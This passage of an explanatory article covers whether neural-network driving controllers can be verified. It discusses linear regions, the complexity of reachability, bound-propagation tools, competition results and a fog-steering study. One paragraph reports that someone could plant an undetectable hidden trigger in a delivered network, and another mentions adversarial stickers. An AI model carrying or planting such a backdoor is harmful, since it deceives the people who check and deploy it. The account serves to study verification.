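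Bollig's lecture notes include two small networks that show what a list of regions can reveal. Both have two inputs and three units. The first always outputs the larger input. The second has different weights, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It gives 3.049 for inputs of 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Judging by these tests, the second network seems to be a slightly inaccurate version of the first.

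However, the weights show that the second network has six regions, and in one of them all three units are off, so the output is always 0.07. The inputs −5 and −4 fall in this region. The network should output the larger one, −4, so it is badly wrong. Tests with positive inputs would never have revealed this error, but anyone who works through the six regions will find it.

### How depth multiplies regions

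Driving networks have many layers, and extra layers can produce far more regions than the single-layer formula allows. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) explained this in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* by comparing each layer to a fold.

Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, and let the first two units produce

*y* = ReLU(2*x*) − ReLU(4*x* − 2)

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *y* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. This folds the input range in half, so inputs of 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4. If the second layer does the same to *y*, the graph has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units each produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer produce at most 21.

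Montúfar and colleagues turned this construction into a general result about how many regions a deep network can have. For a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, the dimensions of an ACAS Xu network, some choice of weights gives at least 2.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> regions. With all 300 units in one layer, the network could have at most about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>.

But the folded pieces are not independent. When a later layer adds a crease, the crease appears in every piece that earlier layers folded together, just as one cut through folded paper leaves many identical holes. The network produces its enormous number of regions by reusing a limited number of weights. Montúfar and colleagues describe the resulting functions as complicated but rigid.

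### How many regions networks have in practice

The folding network works because someone chose its weights very carefully. Montúfar and colleagues showed that slightly changing the weights does not destroy the regions, so the weights do not have to be exact. But this does not mean that training is likely to produce such a network.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions instead of the maximum. When there are more units than inputs, their theorem limits the average number in a given volume of input space to

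(*T* × number of units)<sup>*n*</sup> / *n*!

where *n* is the number of inputs, *n*! is 1 × 2 × … × *n*, and *T* is a constant that depends on how steeply the units respond and how their thresholds are distributed. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. For the total number of regions, they suggest a rule of thumb that drops *T*. It gives about 20 billion for a network of ACAS Xu's dimensions, roughly the same as for a single layer of 300 units.

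The reason is easiest to see with one input. A new region starts wherever a unit switches, so one unit can start many regions only if its sum crosses zero many times as the input increases. This requires either very steep responses or a delicate arrangement of weights like the one in the folding network. Random starting weights rarely have either property, and training does not seem to create them. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) likewise finds that, with one input, each unit adds a constant number of regions on average, and that exponential growth requires very special weights.

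Hanin and Rolnick tested the prediction on networks with three layers of 32 units each. With two inputs, the rule gives 96<sup>2</sup>/2 = 4,608 regions, and the untrained networks had about that many. They then trained the networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task where extra regions should help. The number of regions rose, but never beyond a small multiple of its starting value.

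A more recent count agrees well with the rule. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, trained networks with two inputs and five layers of 25 units to reproduce a hilly surface. The rule predicts about 7,800 regions. The networks had 6,717 on average, or 8,560 when training penalized large weights. A theoretical upper limit they quote is 3.7 trillion.

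*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) infers from such findings that only a small fraction of possible weight settings reach the maximum.

This offers little reassurance about a driving network, for two reasons. First, the number of inputs is still in the exponent, so with 7,056 inputs and 100,000 units, the rule of thumb gives roughly 10<sup>11,000</sup> regions. That is far fewer than the 10<sup>30,103</sup> on-off combinations of the units, but still too many to list. Second, the counts that agree with the rule come from networks with two inputs, or from lines and flat slices through the input space of networks that read images.

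Second, the theorem assumes that no two connections share a weight. Image networks commonly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Hanin and Rolnick believed a similar result holds for these networks but had not checked the details. They also had not proved that *T* stays small during training, although the number of regions stayed close to its initial value in their experiments.

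### Why nobody can simply count them

Researchers can list every region of a small network. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports complete counts for networks that read handwritten digits and have 22 units between input and output. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, divided the work among many processors and listed over a hundred million regions for networks trained on handwritten characters. Their program's running time grows in proportion to the number of regions, so it cannot finish when there are 10<sup>11,000</sup> of them.

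Counting the regions might be easier than listing them, since the single-layer formula gives the maximum number with a few multiplications. But the formula gives the actual number only if the boundaries are in general position, which means roughly that no two are parallel and no more of them meet at a point than there are inputs. In Bollig's second network, all three lines pass through the same point, so there are six regions instead of seven.

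Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, even for a network with a single layer of units. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists widely believe that no method can do this quickly in every case.

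Under the definitions that count distinct linear pieces of the output, a network has more than one region exactly when it cannot be written as a single linear formula. Even checking this is NP-hard for networks with two or more layers of units.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to find out whether any choice of answers meets all the conditions. Stargalla and colleagues give the network one input for each variable, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. They choose the weights so that the output is zero everywhere except in a small bump around each solution. The network therefore has more than one region if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise its output is flat and forms a single region. A fast method for detecting a second region would solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer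 scientists think is impossible.

With 50 variables, the bump could be in any of about 10<sup>15</sup> places, and the output elsewhere does not help locate it. Stargalla and colleagues also show that, if a standard conjecture about these puzzles is true, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For deeper networks, even a rough estimate of the number of regions is hard to get in general.

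These results describe the worst case. A network built to encode a difficult puzzle may have little in common with one trained to steer a car, and Plate and colleagues had no trouble counting several thousand regions in each of their networks. For larger networks, researchers often count the regions in only part of the input space. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes methods that sample points, follow lines or stay within small subspaces. In one case, researchers counted only the regions between successive states of a system controlled by a neural network. Such a count leaves out noise images that no camera would record, but also any situation the system did not encounter.

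### Many regions, fewer behaviours

A network can have many regions but few different driving behaviours. Bollig's first network, which outputs the larger of two numbers, has four regions but only two formulas, since the output is always either the first input or the second. Stargalla and colleagues describe a small network with seven activation patterns but only three formulas. They found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, and the number of regions in this network ranges from three to seven depending on the definition.

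Some differences between formulas also have no practical effect. If two neighbouring regions of a steering network give angles that never differ by more than a hundredth of a degree, they still count as two regions, but no passenger could tell them apart. ACAS Xu is an extreme case. By Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb, one of its networks would have about 20 billion regions. Yet each network replaced fewer than three million states of the lookup table, and it chooses among only five advisories.

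Gamba and colleagues measured how similar neighbouring regions are in VGG8 and ResNet18, two networks that classify small photographs. They started from a photograph, moved in straight steps through slightly shifted copies of it, and counted the regions they crossed. They also measured how far the network's output departed from a straight line between the end points of each step. The two measurements were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If every region added its own distinct behaviour, they should have risen and fallen together.

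Gamba and colleagues also trained increasingly wide versions of ResNet18. The number of regions kept growing, but once the networks were large enough to memorise all their training examples, widening them further brought their outputs closer to linear, because neighbouring regions became more alike. A larger network can therefore have more regions and a simpler response, at least near its training images.

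Other researchers have tried to do without most of the formulas. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) sorted the formulas of networks that read handwritten digits into groups of similar ones. For every type of network tested except ResNet, as few as one or ten groups preserved much of the accuracy. Similarly, Plate and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate their original ones, and the imitations had 36% fewer regions and were almost as accurate.

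None of these experiments involved a car, and "much of the accuracy" is not enough for a safety engineer, because the few cases that a simplified description gets wrong may be the dangerous ones. A single region can also contain very different behaviour. In the region where only unit A of the toy controller is on, braking ranges from almost nothing to 0.6, which it reaches when the car is doing 35 metres per second and the obstacle is 40 metres away. The number of regions is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of behaviours that matter to a driver.

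The first premise holds for a list of individual inputs, and almost certainly for a list of the regions of a large camera network. However, answering a question about a network may not require either list. Plate and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the lowest output of each of their networks over the whole range of inputs, without working through every region. This took an average of 147 seconds for the networks with about 6,700 regions, and 10 seconds for those with about 8,600, which had been trained with the penalty on large weights.

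## Why no general method can answer every question about a network

Plate and colleagues found the lowest output of each of their networks without listing its regions. If a fast method could do this for every network, it would cast doubt on the second premise of the argument from complexity, that no shortcut covers all the situations a car can meet. Computer scientists can largely explain why such a method is unlikely to exist, but their theorems imply less about any single network than people often assume.

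The theorems concern the reachability problem, which is the problem of deciding whether any input in a given set of allowed inputs makes a given network produce an output in a given set of dangerous outputs. Linear inequalities, such as "the distance is at most 5 metres", define both sets. For example, the toy braking controller never leaves the brakes off when an obstacle is less than five metres away and the car is not reversing, so the answer for those inputs and that output is no.

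### Quick to check, slow to find

If a network has a dangerous input, that one input is enough to prove it, because anyone can run the network on it and see the result. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, compare such problems to a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers a computer can check quickly, given the right evidence. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without that evidence. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For a question with *n* = 100 unknowns, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

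A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, and notes that tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations using additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a long-standing warm-up problem for P ≠ NP. Most of the results below depend on P ≠ NP or a closely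 related conjecture.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The best-known proof that reachability is NP-complete is in an appendix to *Reluplex*. It starts from 3-SAT, which was already known to be NP-complete. This is a logic puzzle of the kind that Stargalla and colleagues turned into networks, except that each condition joins three yes-or-no variables or their opposites with "or". A solution again has to meet all the conditions at once. Here is a small example:

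1. A or B or C
2. not A or not B or C
3. A or not B or not C

The proof turns any such puzzle into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. It needs only three building blocks:

NOT: 1 − *a*

OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

AND: add up the results for all the conditions, and require the total to equal the number of conditions

The OR block gives 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. A plain sum would give 2 or 3 when several inputs are 1, and the ReLU prevents this. With the NOT blocks substituted in, the three conditions become

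condition 1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

condition 2 = 1 − ReLU(*a* + *b* − *c* − 1)

condition 3 = 1 − ReLU(*b* + *c* − *a* − 1)

Now suppose that a total of 3 counts as dangerous. The network then gives a dangerous output for any solution to the puzzle:

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
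| ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row reveals a difficulty. The network accepts every number between 0 and 1, and inputs of ½ satisfy every condition, even in a puzzle that has no solution. The network therefore needs an extra output for each variable, such as

check = ½ − ReLU(½ − *a*) − ReLU(*a* − ½)

For inputs from 0 to 1, this is zero only at 0 and 1. If "dangerous" means a total of 3 with every check at zero, a dangerous input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for reachability would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and every other problem in NP.

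The check in the original proof wrongly let in-between values through. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) corrects this and fills a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a yes answer is quick to verify. The original assumed without proof that some dangerous input is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as evidence instead. Each pattern reduces the network to one linear formula, so linear programming, a standard technique, can quickly find a dangerous input with that pattern or show that there is none. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a different construction that needs no check for in-between values, because an in-between input never scores higher than the yes-or-no answers it rounds to.

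### Restrictions that help and restrictions that don't

Sälzer and Lange's corrected proof implies that reachability is easy when a network has few ReLU units, because a computer has to solve at most one linear program per activation pattern. The limit is 16 linear programs for a ReLU network of ALVINN's size, but for an ACAS Xu network it is far more than any computer could solve.

Most other restrictions make less difference. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with one middle layer and one output. It is also NP-complete when the weights and constants can take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number).

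Reachability is NP-complete even when each number is stored in a fixed number of bits, as in a car's computer, instead of being treated as an exact real number. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved this for both fixed-point and floating-point numbers in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. The logic blocks need only the values 0, ½ and 1, which a computer stores exactly, and enough bits to count the conditions, with ten bits being enough for a thousand conditions. If the specification can also refer to individual bits, and the number format is part of the question, the problem can move up to the class PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

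Making the network narrow does not help much either. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that reachability is NP-complete for networks that have many layers but are only four units wide, even with a single input between 0 and 1. The 3-SAT construction above has an input for every variable, but these networks have only one, so they packed all the answers into the digits of one number. In base 4, they write 1 for yes and 3 for no, so "yes, no, no" becomes 0.133, or about 0.484 in decimal. Part of the network tests whether the input is close to a number of this form, and other parts read the digits and evaluate the conditions.

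Coding the input with only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, and the network's output can change gradually across that gap. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because a ReLU network's output cannot jump and the binary numbers that start with 0 run right up to those that start with 1. If the input is guaranteed to be coded in 1s and 3s, three units per layer are enough to make the problem NP-complete. Networks one unit wide are easy to analyse, but for ordinary inputs nobody yet knows how hard the problem is at widths two and three.

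This result also limits the usefulness of testing on a grid. Even with only one input, a puzzle with 300 variables has 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> coded answers between 0 and 1, and any one of them might be the only dangerous input.

Having few inputs helps if the network is shallow. According to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026), exact answers take polynomial time for networks with one middle layer and no added constants, as long as the number of inputs is fixed. The method lists the regions, and its running time has the number of inputs in the exponent, so it is practical for five inputs but not for the 7,056 of a small colour image. For the related task of finding a network's steepest response, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, if a standard conjecture is true, the exponent for any method must grow at least roughly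 in proportion to the number of inputs. A network that steers from camera images has many inputs, units and layers, so none of the known easy cases covers it.

### When the network runs again and again

So far, the network has run only once, but in a car it works in a closed loop. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a very simple loop, in which a network four units wide turns four numbers into four new ones and then takes those as its next input. They asked whether the numbers can ever reach a dangerous set from a given set of starting points. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

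| Limit on steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| Written in digits | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The notation matters because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the question. Writing down a limit of a million steps takes a million tally marks but only seven digits, and each extra digit allows ten times as many steps. NEXP-complete problems are known to have no fast general method, whether or not P equals NP.

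A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. If D is given its own text, it stops if H's answer is that it runs forever, and runs forever if H's answer is that it stops. Either way H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

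Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, built this problem into a control loop. They used a primitive computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions: add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. Such a machine can do anything an ordinary program can, so its halting problem is undecidable too. The network has three inputs, the line number *p* and the two counters, and each run carries out one instruction. Suppose line 4 is "add one to the first counter". The quantity

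ReLU(1 − ReLU(*p* − 4) − ReLU(4 − *p*))

is 1 when *p* is 4 and 0 for every other whole number, so adding it to the first counter carries out the instruction at the right moment. The network needs three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. There is only one starting state, with all three numbers at zero, and the system being controlled is trivial, since its next state is simply whatever the network outputs. Asking whether the loop ever reaches the "stop" line is the same as asking whether the machine halts.

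It is easier, though, to confirm that a car can reach a dangerous state than to confirm that it never will. From a single starting state, a program can follow the loop one step at a time and will eventually find the dangerous state if there is one. If there isn't, it may search forever. Schilling and Zimmermann extended this result to whole sets of starting states for certain simple models of the controlled system, including a type that can describe adaptive cruise control. No program can always provide assurance that a car will never do something.

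There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to real cars. First, the proofs need counters that can grow without limit or numbers with infinitely many digits. If both the controller and the model of the road have finite memory, the loop must eventually repeat a state, and a program could in principle simulate the loop until it does. This is of little practical use, since a single kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2,466</sup> possible states.

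The other reason is that undecidability is not unique to neural networks. Schilling and Zimmermann point out that the problem is already undecidable for sufficiently complicated physical systems with no controller. The same theorem would apply to a car with hand-written software, so it is not a reason to trust learned controllers less than other software.

A real journey also ends. An hour's driving at ALVINN's 15 images a second is 54,000 steps, which an engineer could treat as one network 54,000 times as deep. If linear pieces also describe the car and its surroundings, the question is decidable. It is still NP-complete in general, so limiting the journey's length guarantees that an answer can be found, but finding it could take longer than a human lifetime.

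### Worst cases and ordinary networks

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases. The networks that people train to drive cars may be much easier to analyse than networks built to encode logic puzzles. *Reluplex* found that its search could often ignore many of a network's units, which reduced the work by a factor of ten or more.

Training would presumably never produce perfectly aligned weights, but the hard networks do not seem to depend on them. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) analyses networks built from puzzles, with a small random error added to every weight. Each puzzle either has a solution or fails at least a tenth of its conditions whatever answers are tried. The gap between a safe and a dangerous output then grows with the number of conditions, and errors of around 0.0005 are too small to close it. With 64 conditions,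 the chance that the noise changes the correct verification answer is below 0.04%. Therefore, no exact method can be fast on average for every network with such noise, unless methods that use random choices can solve all NP problems quickly.

But adding noise to a puzzle network does not make it representative of trained networks. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that trained networks are usually hard, and none of the theorems above shows that they are. Ordinary networks may therefore still be easier, and it would take experiments on actual driving networks to show by how much.

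The objection is weaker if the supplier of the network might be dishonest. Wurm describes a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a hidden trigger in a network so that no efficient test can distinguish that network from an honestly trained one. The result applies to the networks such a supplier would typically deliver, not only to rare worst cases.

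Some questions are harder than reachability. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether any sticker would make a network misread every stop sign in a given set of images. Producing a candidate sticker would not quickly confirm that one exists, because someone would still have to show that it works on all the images. Wurm proved that a version of this problem, with a limited choice of values for the sticker, is one level above NP in the standard ranking of difficulty. Determining whether small errors in the stored weights could cause a dangerous output is hard even for networks with no ReLU units, for which ordinary reachability is easy.

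### How far an approximate answer can help

An engineer may not need an exact answer. If a car must never steer more than 5 degrees at motorway speed, it would be enough to know that the network's largest steering angle at that speed is between 2 and 3 degrees.

Guaranteed estimates of this kind can be as hard to get as exact answers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved that even estimating the lowest output of their width-four networks to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* considers a less demanding question, in which a method must answer correctly only when some output comes within a small distance of the dangerous set or every output stays at least twice that distance away. This problem is still NP-complete for networks six units wide, with ReLU or most other common types of unit.

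Similar results hold for the steepest response of a network, which engineers would need to know to choose a safe grid spacing. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that, if a standard conjecture holds, no fast method can guarantee a tight estimate for every network. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) found that estimating it to within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%, is NP-hard even for networks with one input. For networks with two hidden layers, *Parameterized Hardness* reports that the task remains hard however loose the factor. A network has a steepness of zero only when its output is constant, so an estimate that is right to within any factor would show whether the output is constant, and deciding that is NP-hard.

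These results rule out fast methods that always come close to the right answer, but a method can still be both fast and trustworthy if people accept "don't know" as an answer for some networks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* takes this approach to aircraft, for which the exact problem is undecidable because their motion is non-linear. Its method calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the aircraft can reach within a limited time, and probably some that it cannot. If the set contains no collisions, the aircraft is safe for that time. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may not be able to reach that state.

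The second premise is therefore true in theory of any method that has to work for every network. If P ≠ NP, no fast program can correctly answer every reachability question about every network, and for closed loops with no limit on time or memory, no program can do so, however slow. But a car company needs to answer only the questions in its safety case, about the network it intends to sell. It can also make that network easier to analyse, for example by penalising large weights during training, as Plate and colleagues did. No theorem described here rules out a proof that one particular network will always brake for an obstacle five metres away.

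## What can be proved about driving networks in practice

Researchers have produced thousands of proofs about particular networks. Most current tools first calculate a range that the network's output cannot leave. If that range is too wide to answer the question, they divide the problem into smaller ones and try again.

### Pushing a range of inputs through a network

The first stage, bound propagation, passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. A made-up controller for roadworks shows how it works. The controller slows the car when it gets too close to either edge of a narrowed lane. Its inputs are *n*, the number of metres by which roadworks have narrowed the lane on each side, and *p*, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre (negative if the car is to the left):

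R = ReLU(*n* + *p*)

L = ReLU(*n* − *p*)

slowdown = R + L

Suppose the specification limits the slowdown to 2.6 metres per second for any *n* from 0 to 1 and any *p* from −1 to 1. The sum *n* + *p* then lies between −1 and 2, so R lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of L. Adding the two ranges gives a slowdown between 0 and 4. These few additions cover infinitely many inputs, but they do not prove that the slowdown stays within the limit, because 4 is above 2.6.

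The slowdown can never exceed 2. R reaches 2 only when the car is a metre to the right of centre, and L only when it is a metre to the left, and the car cannot be in both places. The calculation gave a higher limit because it treated the two units' ranges as independent, although both units depend on the same *p*. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a similar example in which this method produces a range twice as wide as the true one.

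The error grows with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a tighter method with a version that used plain ranges for part of the calculation. The bounds differed by up to 5.6 for a network with four layers of 256 units and by up to 792 for one with six.

The tighter method, called CROWN, keeps track of how each unit depends on the original inputs. It replaces the bent ReLU graph with straight lines above and below it. If a unit's sum lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output is at most

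*u* × (sum − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

For both R and L, *l* is −1 and *u* is 2, so R is at most ⅔(*n* + *p* + 1) and L is at most ⅔(*n* − *p* + 1). When we add these, *p* cancels and leaves 4/3 × (*n* + 1), which is at most 2.67. This bound is much better than 4, but still just above the limit of 2.6.

### Branch and bound

Cutting the range of *p* into equal pieces and calculating a bound for each piece gives tighter results:

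| Pieces | Highest slowdown, plain ranges | Highest slowdown, CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.33 |

CROWN therefore proves the property after one cut, while plain ranges need four pieces.

Branch and bound automates this process. The program sets aside every piece whose bound is within the limit and cuts the others again. It also runs the network on individual inputs to look for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If the limit were 1.9, no number of cuts would give a proof, but a single run with *n* = 1 and *p* = 0 would give a slowdown of 2, disproving the property. The program stops when no pieces remain, when it finds a counterexample or when it runs out of time.

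Cutting the input range into pieces works well for a handful of inputs, but a small colour image of 7,056 numbers would need far too many pieces, just as it would need too many grid points to test. For images, tools often branch on whether a unit is on or off instead. In the roadworks controller, the slowdown is 2*n* if both units are on, *n* + *p* if only R is on, and *n* − *p* if only L is on. None of these can exceed 2, so three cases are enough to find the exact maximum. A large network can require exponentially many cases, as the worst-case theorems suggest, but good bounds often make most of them unnecessary.

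Graphics processors can work on thousands of cases at once, but memory is a constraint. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about four gigabytes before any bounds are calculated. Splitting the stored weights between two processors reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged.

### The 2026 verification competition

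Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a tool scores by giving a correct proof or a valid counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI coding program Claude Code.

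Verification tools have improved greatly on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 units each. Some of the 186 questions about these networks originally took days to answer, and attempts to answer others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per question, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

Another set consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, much like the networks in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The puzzles have up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. NP-complete problems can therefore be manageable at this size.

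The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, or learned numbers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in that set. But like most of the competition's questions about images, these properties concern small changes to chosen pictures, and some allow only one pixel to change. A typical question is whether the network's label for a photograph could change if every pixel value can rise or fall by a small amount. For the small colour image, letting each number change by one brightness level already allows more than 10<sup>3,366</sup> variants, which would all look like the same photograph to a person. A proof that covers them doesn't apply to a photograph taken half a metre further down the road.

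The traffic-sign questions are closer to driving, and the results were much worse. The 45 questions cover three networks designed for small onboard computers, with three photographs for each network and five sizes of permitted change. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and proved none. These counterexamples come from at most nine photographs, so they are weak evidence of how often such networks misread signs.

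Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but even then some properties take too long to check. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way, with 10,000 properties each. The verification tool α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per property, timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. It timed out most often, on 14% of properties, with a network that labelled 85% of its test photographs correctly. The tool could prove for only 60% of the photographs that the network's label was correct and that small changes would not alter it. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labelled only 58% of photographs correctly.

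The tools can also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding causes further trouble. In a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one question received both a proof and a counterexample. None of the tools lost points for this. The rules accept a counterexample that misses the exact condition by up to 0.0001, which may explain the overlap, but they do not treat it as evidence against another tool's proof. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that other programs can check.

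The winner's 94% success rate does not predict how well it would do on a carmaker's network, because the people who proposed the questions often chose hard ones and sometimes removed those that a basic method could already answer.

### Four steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) studied whether a network would keep a car in its lane when visibility changed. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, a paper from Western Michigan University, they trained four small networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 using a front camera. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial, a main road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, night and low sun. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units, and the arterial ones had 50,944 and 101,888.

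To describe fog to the verifier, Ghalan and colleagues captured a clear image and a foggy image from exactly the same camera position, and blended them:

image = clear image + *s* × (foggy image − clear image)

The fog strength *s* runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). The verifier therefore had one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of pixel values. It split the range of *s* into 16 pieces and used CROWN to calculate how far the steering could move from its value in the clear image.

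The next step was to decide how large a steering error was acceptable. The car had 0.67 metres (2.19 feet) of room on each side. If a steering error of *e* radians lasts for *T* seconds, the car moves sideways by approximately

*v*<sup>2</sup> × *T*<sup>2</sup> × *e* / (2 × *W*)

where *v* is its speed and *W* is the distance between its axles. Ghalan and colleagues held the speed at 20 mph and set *T* to 1.85 seconds, so an error of about 0.84 degrees would use up all the room. They averaged the steering changes along the road, and issued a certificate if no combination of strengths could push the average past this limit.

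Each position could have its own strength. The arterial had 133 positions, so testing just ten strengths at each would mean 10<sup>133</sup> combinations. The calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers also had each network drive three laps in each condition, at full strength:

| Road | Training | Condition | Driving | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane | Yes |
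| Highway | Clear only | Night, low sun | Left lane | No |
| Highway | All four | Fog, night, low sun | Stayed in lane | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog, night, low sun | Left lane | No |
| Arterial | All four | Fog, night | Stayed in lane | No |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | Stayed in lane | Yes |

The table leaves out clear conditions, in which every network gets a certificate automatically because the method measures changes from the clear image.

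Verification and driving agreed in all six highway cases. However, Ghalan and colleagues had chosen *T* by looking at the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on that same highway. They had also tried judging networks by their worst single image, but dropped this criterion because it rejected networks that drove well. The highway results are therefore partly a product of fitting. The two methods agreed in four of six cases on the arterial, which is a fairer test because they reused the same *T* there.

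In the two cases that disagreed, fog and night for the network trained in all conditions, no constant strength of fog or darkness pushed the average past the limit. Varying the strength along the road did, but the average still reached only about 1.2 times the limit. The fog would have to thicken and thin about every 14 metres in just the pattern that kept pushing the steering to the same side. Refusing a certificate was correct under the study's definition, but the refusal is weak evidence of danger on a real road.

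The low-sun certificate is more worrying, because the car drifted the full 2.19 feet on the low-sun laps, leaving no margin. The certificate covers only the steering change that low sun causes, not the errors the network also makes in clear conditions. With the same network, the car drifted by up to 1.30 feet on clear laps.

The study's main claim is that verification can find failures between the conditions that engineers test. Its evidence comes from the arterial network trained only in clear conditions. In fog, this network's average steering change was 0.69 of the limit at full strength but 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 of the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60. The network would have passed in both conditions if engineers had tested it only at full strength.

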